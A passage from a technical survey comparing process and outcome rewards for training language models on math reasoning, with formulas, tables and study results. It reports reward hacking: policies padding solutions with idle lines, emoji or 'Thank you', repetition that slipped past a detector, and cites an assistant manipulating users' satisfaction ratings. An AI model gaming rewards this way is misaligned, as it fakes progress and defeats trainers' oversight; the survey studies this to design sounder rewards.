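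The guess in the triangle problem would also be harmless if the policy went on to check it. A height of 12 would split the base into $\sqrt{13^2 - 12^2} = 5$ and $\sqrt{15^2 - 12^2} = 9$, which add up to 14 as required, so the check would prove the guess. But in the main phase of PRM800K, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so a rater who marked the guess negative would never have labelled the check. The rater might have accepted the step if it had said "Suppose the height is 12" instead of "the height is probably 12".

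The forecast also undervalues the check. The policy already had the right height, so checking it hardly changes the chance of answering 84, and the line that makes the solution valid has an advantage of about zero.

### Abandoning a line of attack

Lightman and colleagues also show a failed attempt at the remainder problem. The attempt includes the idea of trying values of $t$ one by one and the remark that this "might take a long time", then switches to algebra. A false factorisation there leads to $t = 1$. A claim to have checked this answer follows, although $1 \times 3$ leaves a remainder of 3.

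There are only eleven odd numbers to try, and the ninth is 17. The process reward model scored the change of plan as acceptable and the factorisation as an error. A rater would do the same, because looking for a shortcut is reasonable and the mistake came later. But if this solver multiplies more reliably than it factorises, its chance of success fell when it changed plan, and an accurate forecast would have dropped at that step.

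The value of abandoning an approach depends on the policy. Suppose the policy in the triangle problem starts with coordinates, then writes "this is getting messy, so let me start again". If that returns it to the original five choices, the sentence has an advantage of $0.40 - 0.05 = +0.35$ under the first policy and $0.60 - 0.75 = -0.15$ under the improved one. A rater sees the same reasonable sentence both times. Under the first policy, the forecast rises even though the restart adds no mathematics, as it does when a policy notices its own error.

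One argument for the rater's label is that a policy that drops every method it can't yet finish gets little practice at finishing, so the low forecasts for those methods may never improve. A positive label keeps a valid method in use for longer.

### Restating the goal

The rater lets a restatement of the question pass because it is true, easy to check, and can remind a solver to find a difference rather than a total. The predictor's estimate can also reflect this benefit. The restatement's advantage will be positive if it helps a policy that often misreads questions and zero if it doesn't help, whereas a human label stays neutral in both cases.

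This works only if the score is the advantage. When Setlur and colleagues added a strong solver's $Q$ to the reward, their policy learned to open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The strong solver was likely to succeed both before and after this step, so the step received a high score without making any progress.

### Would a perfect forecast make the labels redundant?

A rater's step labels seem unnecessary if the value function is perfect. A policy that always takes the step with the highest achievable action value already gets as many right answers as it can, so step labels could not increase that number.

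Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the stronger result that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. For written solutions, this follows because the advantages along a solution add up to $R - V^{\mu}(x)$ under any policy $\mu$, including one that did not write the solution. The value $V^{\mu}(x)$ depends only on the problem, so a policy that maximises the total of these step scores also maximises the outcome reward. Action values lack this property, because every restatement adds another 0.40 to the total, and Jia and colleagues show that using them as rewards can lead to a worse policy. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) proves that, in deterministic problems, the optimal policy's advantages can replace the reward function.

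Jia and colleagues also ask how much data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each solution. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the rewards along each solution add up to its total. The error in predicting how well a new policy will do is then at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes any given step than the policy that produced the data, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. They conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Those factors can be large. With everything else fixed, keeping the same guarantee for 20 steps as for one takes $20^3 = 8{,}000$ times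 as many solutions, though the real requirement may be much lower than this upper bound.

These results don't make correctness labels redundant, because the proofs assume that the outcome reward contains everything that matters. Jia and colleagues define that reward as the sum of the true step rewards, so a bad step must lower the total. An answer check, however, gives 1 both to a solution that derives the height and to one that guesses it. Advantages always sum to the answer check minus a constant, so they cannot penalise a flaw that the check misses.

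A better solver doesn't help. Setlur and colleagues point out that the formula for the chance of a positive hard label, $1 - (1 - Q)^N$, also gives the action value of a solver that makes $N$ attempts from each point and keeps any success. With 100 attempts, all five steps in the triangle problem, including the slip, have action values above 0.99. A perfect solver could reach 84 from any of them, so its advantages would all be zero. A value function distinguishes between steps only when its policy is fallible. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* links value to correctness by assuming that the optimal policy's next step after a correct state is more likely to be right than wrong. This assumption allows for mistakes but doesn't cover an invalid step that gives the right answer.

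Whether a flawed step leads to a wrong answer can depend on the question. Besta and colleagues illustrate step scores with the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ and the step "substitute $y = \sqrt{1 - x^2}$", which loses the lower half of the circle. If the task is to find the largest value of $x + y$, the answer is still $\sqrt{2}$, so a perfect forecast would not fall. But the same substitution gives −1 instead of $-\sqrt{2}$ when the task is to find the smallest value.

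Correctness labels can sometimes be used to choose between steps that the outcome reward scores equally. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, study language models that choose actions to gather evidence. They prove that maximising the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if, at every point, every action ranked best by the step rewards is also among the best by the outcome. Suppose a policy can only derive the height or guess it, and both are equally likely to lead to 84. A label that favours the derivation meets the condition, so following it doesn't reduce the number of right answers. If the rater's label instead favours a step that is less likely to lead to 84, following it does.

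In practice, imperfect forecasts can help detect invalid steps. A learned forecaster may penalise an invalid step because similar steps usually lead to wrong answers, even when this one doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labels where rollouts and an AI judge agreed, located 53.9% of the errors on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. The agreement rule probably removed most such solutions from the training data, because the rollouts would have labelled the wrong step correct and the judge would have labelled it incorrect. The model must therefore have learned to recognise many of these errors from solutions where similar errors led to wrong answers. Even the 72-billion-parameter version located only 58.1%.

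Another response is to improve the outcome check. In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues trained scorers on a stricter outcome label, which passed a solution only if their large process reward model accepted every step. These scorers picked right answers noticeably more often than scorers trained on ordinary answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary checks passing solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Scorers trained on step labels did better still, so step labels were useful even when the outcome label already accounted for the reasoning, at least when training a scorer on limited data.

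Uesato and colleagues expect process-based and outcome-based feedback to diverge more outside mathematics, where an undesirable action can improve the measured outcome. Their example is an assistant that manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. A policy may learn to exploit this difference between the two signals.

A stricter check would settle only part of the disagreement in the triangle problem. If it gives 1 only to solutions with the right answer and no unjustified or uncorrected step, and the policy never goes back to justify its guess, then the guess's $Q$ falls to 0 and the value of the bare problem falls to 0.30. The guess's advantage changes from +0.30 to −0.30, which agrees with the rater. The coordinates step still has an advantage of −0.25 despite its positive label, and this would change only if the policy could finish the algebra.

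## What happens when step scores are paid as reward

Adding up step scores as reward can ruin a policy even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a process reward model gives every correct step 0.95, and the trainer adds these scores to an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. A four-step solution with the right answer receives $4 \times 0.95 + 1 = 4.8$. Another response restates the question twelve times in different words and never answers it. Each restatement is true, so its score is accurate, and the response receives $12 \times 0.95 = 11.4$.

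### Sum, product, minimum and difference

Other ways of combining the scores rank the two responses differently. The last row of the table instead uses changes in value, for a policy that solves the problem 40% of the time.

| Total reward | Four steps, right answer | Twelve idle lines, no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores, plus outcome | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Product of step scores | 0.81 | 0.54 |
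| Lowest step score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum of changes in value | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, because every line that scores above zero raises the total. A product shrinks with every line, which removes the incentive to pad but creates one to stop early. A response consisting only of "Thank you" contains no error, so it could score 0.95 and beat the four-step solution. Under the minimum the two tie, but the minimum also favours short responses, because an extra line can lower it but never raise it. Adding the outcome reward to the product or the minimum gives the right answer the highest reward, but on problems the policy can't yet solve, "Thank you" still scores highest.

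Rewarding each step with the change in value ranks the responses correctly. The idle lines leave the value unchanged and earn no reward, while ending without an answer earns −0.4 because the value drops from its starting 0.4 to zero.

### When extra rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the prefix, called a potential, that equals 0 once the solution has ended. At each step the trainer adds

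$$F_h = \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$$

to the ordinary reward. The potential-based shaping theorem states that any policy that is optimal with these additions is also optimal without them. For a written solution the proof is one line, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} (r_h + F_h) = R + \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = R - \Phi(x)$$

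$\Phi(x)$ depends only on the problem, so the policy can't influence it. Every solution to that problem loses the same amount, and their order stays the same. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the added reward becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$, and the terms cancel in the same way. The last row of the table is the case $\Phi = V$.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary summing of correctness scores, because the policy keeps the points. A prefix contains every earlier line, so a trainer could define $\Phi$ as the running total of the scores, and each difference would then equal the latest score. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the trainer would have to take back all 3.8 points from the four-step solution and all 11.4 from the idle one, leaving totals of 1 and 0.

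Shaping rewards, like advantages, can't penalise a flaw that the answer check misses, though they may help a policy find right answers sooner. If a step score makes sound reasoning part of the goal, the theorem doesn't cover it, and the trainer needs another way to prevent padding.

### Padding and planning

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the plain sum with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained the process reward model on hard rollout labels, with eight endings per step. The policy solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training on answer checks alone. With step scores added to the answer checks, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data, and later passes made it worse.

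One response shows how this happened. The problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence, and the policy begins with lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which score 0.98 and 0.97. Later lines are a single word or an emoji and score only 0.12 to 0.20. Because these scores are positive, each line still adds to the total, which reaches 146.

Human labels do not prevent this. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the model the Qwen team trained on the same labels. When they used its summed scores to train a policy, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th update, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems made no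 difference.

When step scores were summed as the reward, the policy learned to plan without solving. Cheng and colleagues analyse one response with three lines of planning followed by six lines of working, some of which are wrong. Training on the summed scores made the planning lines more likely and the wrong working less likely, so the policy could improve its score by planning and then stopping. Human raters had seen a similar drift into harmless lines in the first phase of PRM800K.

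The twelve idle lines earn 11.4 even with no errors in the step scores, so a more accurate scorer of the same kind would not fix the problem. Errors do make it worse, and a 2024 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, attributes the problem to errors accumulating as the scores are summed.

### Clipping and Delta

Some obvious fixes fail. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and padded them with repeated steps or lines such as "Step done." Some padded versions still earned higher rewards than the originals, whether the fix was a fixed penalty per step or dividing the reward by the number of steps. Normalising the scores during training delayed the drop in accuracy but didn't prevent it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

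Two other fixes worked better. The first, clipping, replaces a step's score $r$ with $\min(r - \eta, 0)$ for some threshold $\eta$. Steps that score at least $\eta$ then get zero reward and lower-scoring steps get a negative one, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total.

The second, called Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. Most of the terms cancel, and if both rewards have a weight of 1, the total from step $h$ onwards is

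$$r_h + R$$

for every step but the last. Each step gets credit for its own score and the final outcome, but none for the scores of later lines. The idle response now totals 0.95 and the four-step solution 1.95. Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, since shaping would subtract the current score from the next. Under Delta, the total still depends on how well the first step scores, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

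The two repairs removed the damage, but the step scores then added little. With both repairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 31.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 30.6% for answer checks alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with up to 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding the repaired step scores changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when each model gave its most probable answer, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when answers were sampled randomly.

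Later proposals also adjust the score itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists one method that corrects rewards using local averages and another that trains a separate estimator of length bias and penalises each step accordingly.

### Paying for the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' own method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. A step's credit is the lowest score from that step onwards, except that steps after the worst one get nothing. Suppose a scorer gives correct steps positive scores and wrong steps negative ones. For an invented three-step solution, the credits before subtracting a baseline are:

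| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2, wrong | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3, correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The sum gives even the wrong step positive credit, because a good score follows it. The minimum penalises the wrong step and the step that led to it. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but transform each score first:

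$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

This kept training stable for much longer. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with step scores alone averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the updates. Combining step scores with answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the averages for the three training methods lie between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also did best on two other models, by 2 to 3 points.

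These scores come from the best saved version of each policy, which matters because training on step scores alone eventually failed in every run. In the main run it failed at about the 270th update, when the policy learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a line can't reflect that no solution follows. Answer checks on some of the problems prevented this failure.

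The choice of baseline caused another failure when Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward once for every step. Solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. A valid baseline can't depend on what the policy writes, but the total subtracted here depended on the number of steps, which the policy chooses.

Answer checks did not stop every kind of exploitation either. In a run with doubled process rewards, some responses with right answers became long and repetitive at the 361st update, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to responses that a detector flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

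### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use the product. Their conditional reward model estimates $w_h$, the probability that step $h$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is $\log(1 - w_h)$, and the rewards along a solution add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log(1 - w_h) = \log \prod_{h=1}^{H} (1 - w_h)$$

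If every $1 - w_h$ is 0.95, the four-step solution gets a total reward of −0.21 and the twelve idle lines get −0.62. No step's reward can be above zero, so padding a solution never raises its total.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive this reward from the shaping theorem, using the logarithm of the product of the step scores so far as the potential. But this potential does not return to zero at the end, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the model's own estimate that the solution is correct, so training on them is closer to training on a learned outcome score split among the steps. The paper also describes the product as the likelihood of eventually reaching a right answer. It can't be an accurate forecast, because it can never rise, while the real chance of success rises when the policy gets past a difficult step.

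The model learns from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. For a solution with a wrong answer, it learns that the solution failed and which step first made the correct answer unreachable. The model was then used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and several rewards were compared on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

| Reward for the policy | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
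|---|---|---|
| Answer checks alone | | 43.7% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% | |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the averages are noisy. Adding answer checks to the conditional reward lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems. The two rewards differed more clearly in their effect on behaviour. Under the ordinary process reward model, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became almost entirely repetitive. One response began as a normal solution about an arithmetic sequence, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and finally just "Let". The conditional reward did not cause this during the reported training.

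### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues changed what the step score measures. They reward a step for raising the chance of success of a second policy, the prover. The prover, written $\mu$, need not write the solutions. A model called a process advantage verifier learns from rollouts to predict the prover's advantage $A^\mu$, and the training update weights each step by

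$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s_h, a_h)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. If $\mu = \pi$, subtracting the usual baseline $V^\pi(s_h)$ leaves $(1 + \alpha) A^\pi(s_h, a_h)$. This is the outcome-only update multiplied by a constant, so the extra term has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The argument assumes exact values, so a more accurate estimate of the policy's own advantage can still help by reducing noise, as VinePPO showed.

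### Credit for one step or for all that follow

With a different prover, the result depends on an easily missed detail. Suppose a three-step solution ends with a wrong answer, and the prover's chance of success changes as follows.

| Step | Prover's chance, before → after | Its own advantage | Sum of advantages from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 → 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
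| 3 | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the rewards that come after it. The last column does this, and each entry equals $R - V^\mu(s_h)$, with $R = 0$ here. The prover's value depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline. On average, the full weight on a step becomes

$$(1 + \alpha)\, Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) - \alpha V^\mu(s_h)$$

and the second term has no effect on the average update. With this crediting, any prover would do no more than change the step size and the noise.

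Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own advantage. They treat the distribution of prefixes as fixed when computing the gradient, so a step gets no credit for the prefixes it leads to. The first step above gets +0.3 even though the solution failed. They argue that rewarding such steps is the main benefit, because the policy keeps proposing promising first steps before it can finish the solutions.

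Crediting steps this way also loses the shaping theorem's guarantee. Suppose the policy in the triangle problem has learned to finish the coordinates method, and its earlier version is the prover. The policy's own advantages are now +0.15 for coordinates and +0.10 for deriving the height, but the prover's are still −0.35 and +0.30. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are −0.20 and +0.40, so the update favours deriving the height even though that method now works less often. The same happens for any $\alpha$ above about 0.08.

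Jia and colleagues' theorem on advantages as process rewards applies to the summed version, which for written solutions is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$. The theorem identifies the best policy but not how quickly training will find it. They suggest that when process supervision outperforms outcome supervision in practice, the cause is probably limitations of the algorithms, not a basic lack of information in outcomes. Setlur and colleagues' gains are consistent with that, since those gains depend on how the algorithm assigns credit.

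### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A prover that almost never succeeds is as uninformative as a near-perfect one, because its advantages are also close to zero. A prover that makes $K$ attempts with the original policy, and succeeds if any of them does, falls between these extremes. The table shows how much such a prover's action value, $1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$, differs between two possible next steps.

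| Attempts, $K$ | Policy succeeds 1% or 3% of the time | Policy succeeds 50% or 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A moderately strong prover therefore magnifies differences between steps on hard problems and shrinks them on easier ones. It never reverses the policy's ranking of the steps, but a prover based on a different model can.

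Setlur and colleagues also give a theorem in which the improvement from one policy update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages, even if these are only loosely related to the policy's own. But the proof drops a minus sign, and the variance term disappears when the sign is corrected. If the policy succeeds equally often whichever step it takes, making some steps more likely can't immediately raise its success rate, however much the prover's advantages vary.

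The correct expression is easy to work out. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the update changes each step's probability by a fraction $\eta$ times its score relative to the average. Multiplying these changes by the policy's advantages gives the immediate gain from the new choice at one prefix:

$$\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)^2\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

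The prover contributes only the second term, which is large when the prover's advantages are large and mostly have the same sign as the policy's. When success is rare, the prover with $K$ attempts has advantages about $K$ times the policy's, so the gain is about $1 + \alpha K$ times what outcomes alone would give. This is like raising the learning rate only where the policy rarely succeeds. The formula covers a single update, so it doesn't account for steps that become useful only after the policy has learned to continue from them.

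A toy experiment is consistent with this. The policy had to produce a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in a ten-token output and got a reward of 1 only if the whole sequence appeared. Training on outcomes alone was ineffective. With a moderately better prover, the policy succeeded every time after 350 updates. Setlur and colleagues varied a parameter that controls the prover's strength. The model that supplied the policy's starting data had a value of 5. Provers with values between 8 and 15 helped, while weaker and stronger ones had advantages close to zero on most prefixes.

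### Why policies learned to rephrase the question

In several training runs, policies trained with a strong prover's $Q^\mu$ learned to open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Setlur and colleagues describe these policies as producing only rephrasings, but in the four examples they print, the policy goes on to choose a formula and attempt an answer, which is right in one of the four.

At any one prefix, $Q^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ differ by a constant, $V^\mu(s)$, so an update that considered every possible next step would be the same with either score. Real training uses only the steps that the policy samples. A strong prover's $Q$ is close to 1 for almost all of them, so each sampled step gets about $\alpha$ of extra reward, and an opening line that is already common can become more common. A learned baseline should cancel this effect, but only if it is accurate. The advantage already has $V^\mu(s)$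 subtracted, so a rephrasing scores about zero. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to this reduction in noise.

### Results for prover advantages, and what followed

The 2024 experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models on MATH. In beam search with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, ranking unfinished solutions by $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$ was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. According to the paper's summary, it was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. In a test on the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter one.

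After reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies were more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and they matched the outcome-only result about six times sooner. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning. It was kept fixed, and both policies soon surpassed it, but the gains continued. Progress was weighted heavily, with $\alpha$ set to 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. The example of the coordinates method suggests that giving a fixed prover this much weight could eventually limit a policy's improvement. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would help, but did not test it.

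Training on progress also raised the rate at which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeded, by more than 7% over outcome training for every $N$ up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that its attempts had become too similar. With beam search, the policy trained on progress also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

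These models were small, and their responses were at most 512 tokens long. Soon afterwards, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 showed how much training with answer checks alone could achieve. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. PURE and the conditional reward model revived the approach in 2025, but neither team included prover advantages in its training comparisons.

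*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the step rewards it tried gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. It tried several ways of splitting a solution into steps, with scores from an AI judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from the policy's own uncertainty. Where a plausible step reward existed, it was very different for linear algebra than for logical inference.

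## How models trained on each signal behave

A policy can give more right answers without writing sounder steps, so accuracy alone doesn't show what the policy has learned from a signal. The cleanest test would be to train three copies of one policy, each on a different signal (human labels, rollout labels or a critic's forecasts), keep everything else the same, and count how many steps of each kind the copies write. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead compared two or three signals at a time, usually while changing something else as well.

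### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind, with a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They used expert iteration, in which the policy writes many solutions and learns to imitate the ones that a selection rule keeps. Final-answer training kept solutions with the right answer. ORM training kept the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest out of 96. PRM training chose each step the same way, using scores from the process reward model, which was trained on human labels.

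Some policies started from a prompt with five worked examples, while others first learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem and a reward model chose one. The low end of each range in the table counts only errors that both raters flagged, and the high end counts errors that at least one rater flagged.

| Starting point | Training signal | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
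|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | No further training | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answers | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

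When training started from five examples, using the outcome reward model more than halved trace error. That result depends on counting errors that only one rater saw. If both raters must agree, final-answer training does slightly better, by about one solution in the 200 that raters checked for each policy. Some of the improvement may also come from stricter selection, since the outcome model's rule kept only one solution in 96, while the final-answer rule kept every correct one.

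When models first learn to imitate human-written solutions, the three signals can't be ranked. The trace error rates of the models trained on them differ by less than half a percentage point, and all three are within about one point of the policy trained without reinforcement learning. Imitating clean solutions and then having a reward model choose among 96 attempts left little for the training signal to improve.

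Using a reward model to choose solutions also hides how well the policy reasons on its own. Without one, trace error was 11.4% before final-answer training and 12.1% after it, not a significant change. Uesato and colleagues don't report this figure for the other two signals. They do report how often each policy's most probable solution had a wrong answer, which was 35.0% after final-answer training, 34.4% after PRM training and 31.2% after ORM training. By this measure, training with the PRM's human labels reduced errors by only 0.6 percentage points compared with checking final answers.

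This is not a fair test of human labels either. The process reward model (PRM) started from the outcome model's parameters, so it had already learned from final answers. It also chose one step at a time, which had worked slightly worse in early test-time trials than choosing among complete solutions. No PRM run began from the five-example start, where the signal seemed to matter most.

The experiment shows that, at least on GSM8K, a model trained with scores from a forecaster trained only on outcomes can make about as few reasoning errors as a model trained with human labels. On that dataset, the forecaster's scores happened to follow the human labels more closely than they followed the outcomes.

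### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

By 2025 the largest reasoning projects were training on answer checks. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and they are hard to label because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. The third reason is that a policy trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting it, and retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still thought such models were useful for ranking answers and guiding search.

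The labelling objection applies more to correctness labels than to forecasts, because rollouts and critics require only the final answer. DeepSeek published no figures for its attempts, so we can't tell from them which kind of label failed, or how badly.

Proofs have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek went back to rewarding the reasoning for them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a trained verifier grades whole proofs, and the policy earns reward both for its proof's grade and for assessing that proof accurately. This signal is prescriptive, although it doesn't score separate steps.

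### What answer checks do to the working

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a simple model of what answer checks reward. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the policy's reasoning is valid, and $\epsilon$ the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is $\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is then

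$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose valid reasoning always reaches the correct answer and invalid reasoning reaches it with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the policy reasons validly half the time, 9% of its correct answers come from invalid reasoning. That share falls to 2% if it reasons validly 80% of the time, and rises to 83% if it does so only 2% of the time. Training on answer checks should therefore improve the reasoning on problems the policy can learn to solve properly, but mostly reward luck on problems far beyond its ability.

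*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. Training on answers alone raises this success rate from very early on, and the gain carries over to unseen problems. Ye and colleagues had Claude look for flaws in solutions where a 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer. Claude found flaws in 26% of these solutions before reinforcement learning and in 8% after training on answer checks. The two samples may not cover the same problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

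*FAPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that right answers with flawed reasoning persist steadily throughout training. They help at first, as shortcuts to answers the policy can't yet derive, but may later reinforce unreliable habits. They may persist because, as the policy improves, it becomes able to solve harder problems by luck.

Training on answer checks also changes how models write out their reasoning. According to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), many models trained this way drift towards listing tentative branches, revising earlier steps and correcting themselves. A PRM800K rater would mark some of those branches as wrong, but the answer check applies no penalty for a wrong step that the policy later abandons.

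The model that reinforcement learning starts from matters here, as it did for Uesato and colleagues. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether an outside checker could reach the answer from that reasoning. Both measures improved during reinforcement learning when supervised training came first.

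### Paying for sound working

The closest thing to a count of particular steps comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They took right-answer solutions by a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on answer checks and sorted the flaws into six categories. Numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, accounted for 22 of the 131 flaws they counted. Another category is the "miracle step", where the right result appears with no derivation.

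They then trained the same base model again with PPO, changing only the reward. The new reward model scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. These are the counts for four kinds of flaw in right-answer solutions:

| Flaw | Trained on answer checks | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
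| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors became more common, probably because the policy wrote out more of its reasoning and so had more chances to make them. Longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass verification, so adding length wasn't an easy way to look rigorous. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

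This is good evidence that a prescriptive reward changes which steps a policy writes. It isn't evidence about scoring steps separately, because each solution got a single score. Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model that wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Humans checked Gemini's judgements and found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy.

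Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) got a less clear-cut result from rewarding individual steps in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using GRPO with the same settings each time. Their process reward is the proportion of steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, so a correct step that isn't in the reference earns no credit. The reward also penalizes solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

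| Reward | Right answers | Valid working | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| Matching steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |

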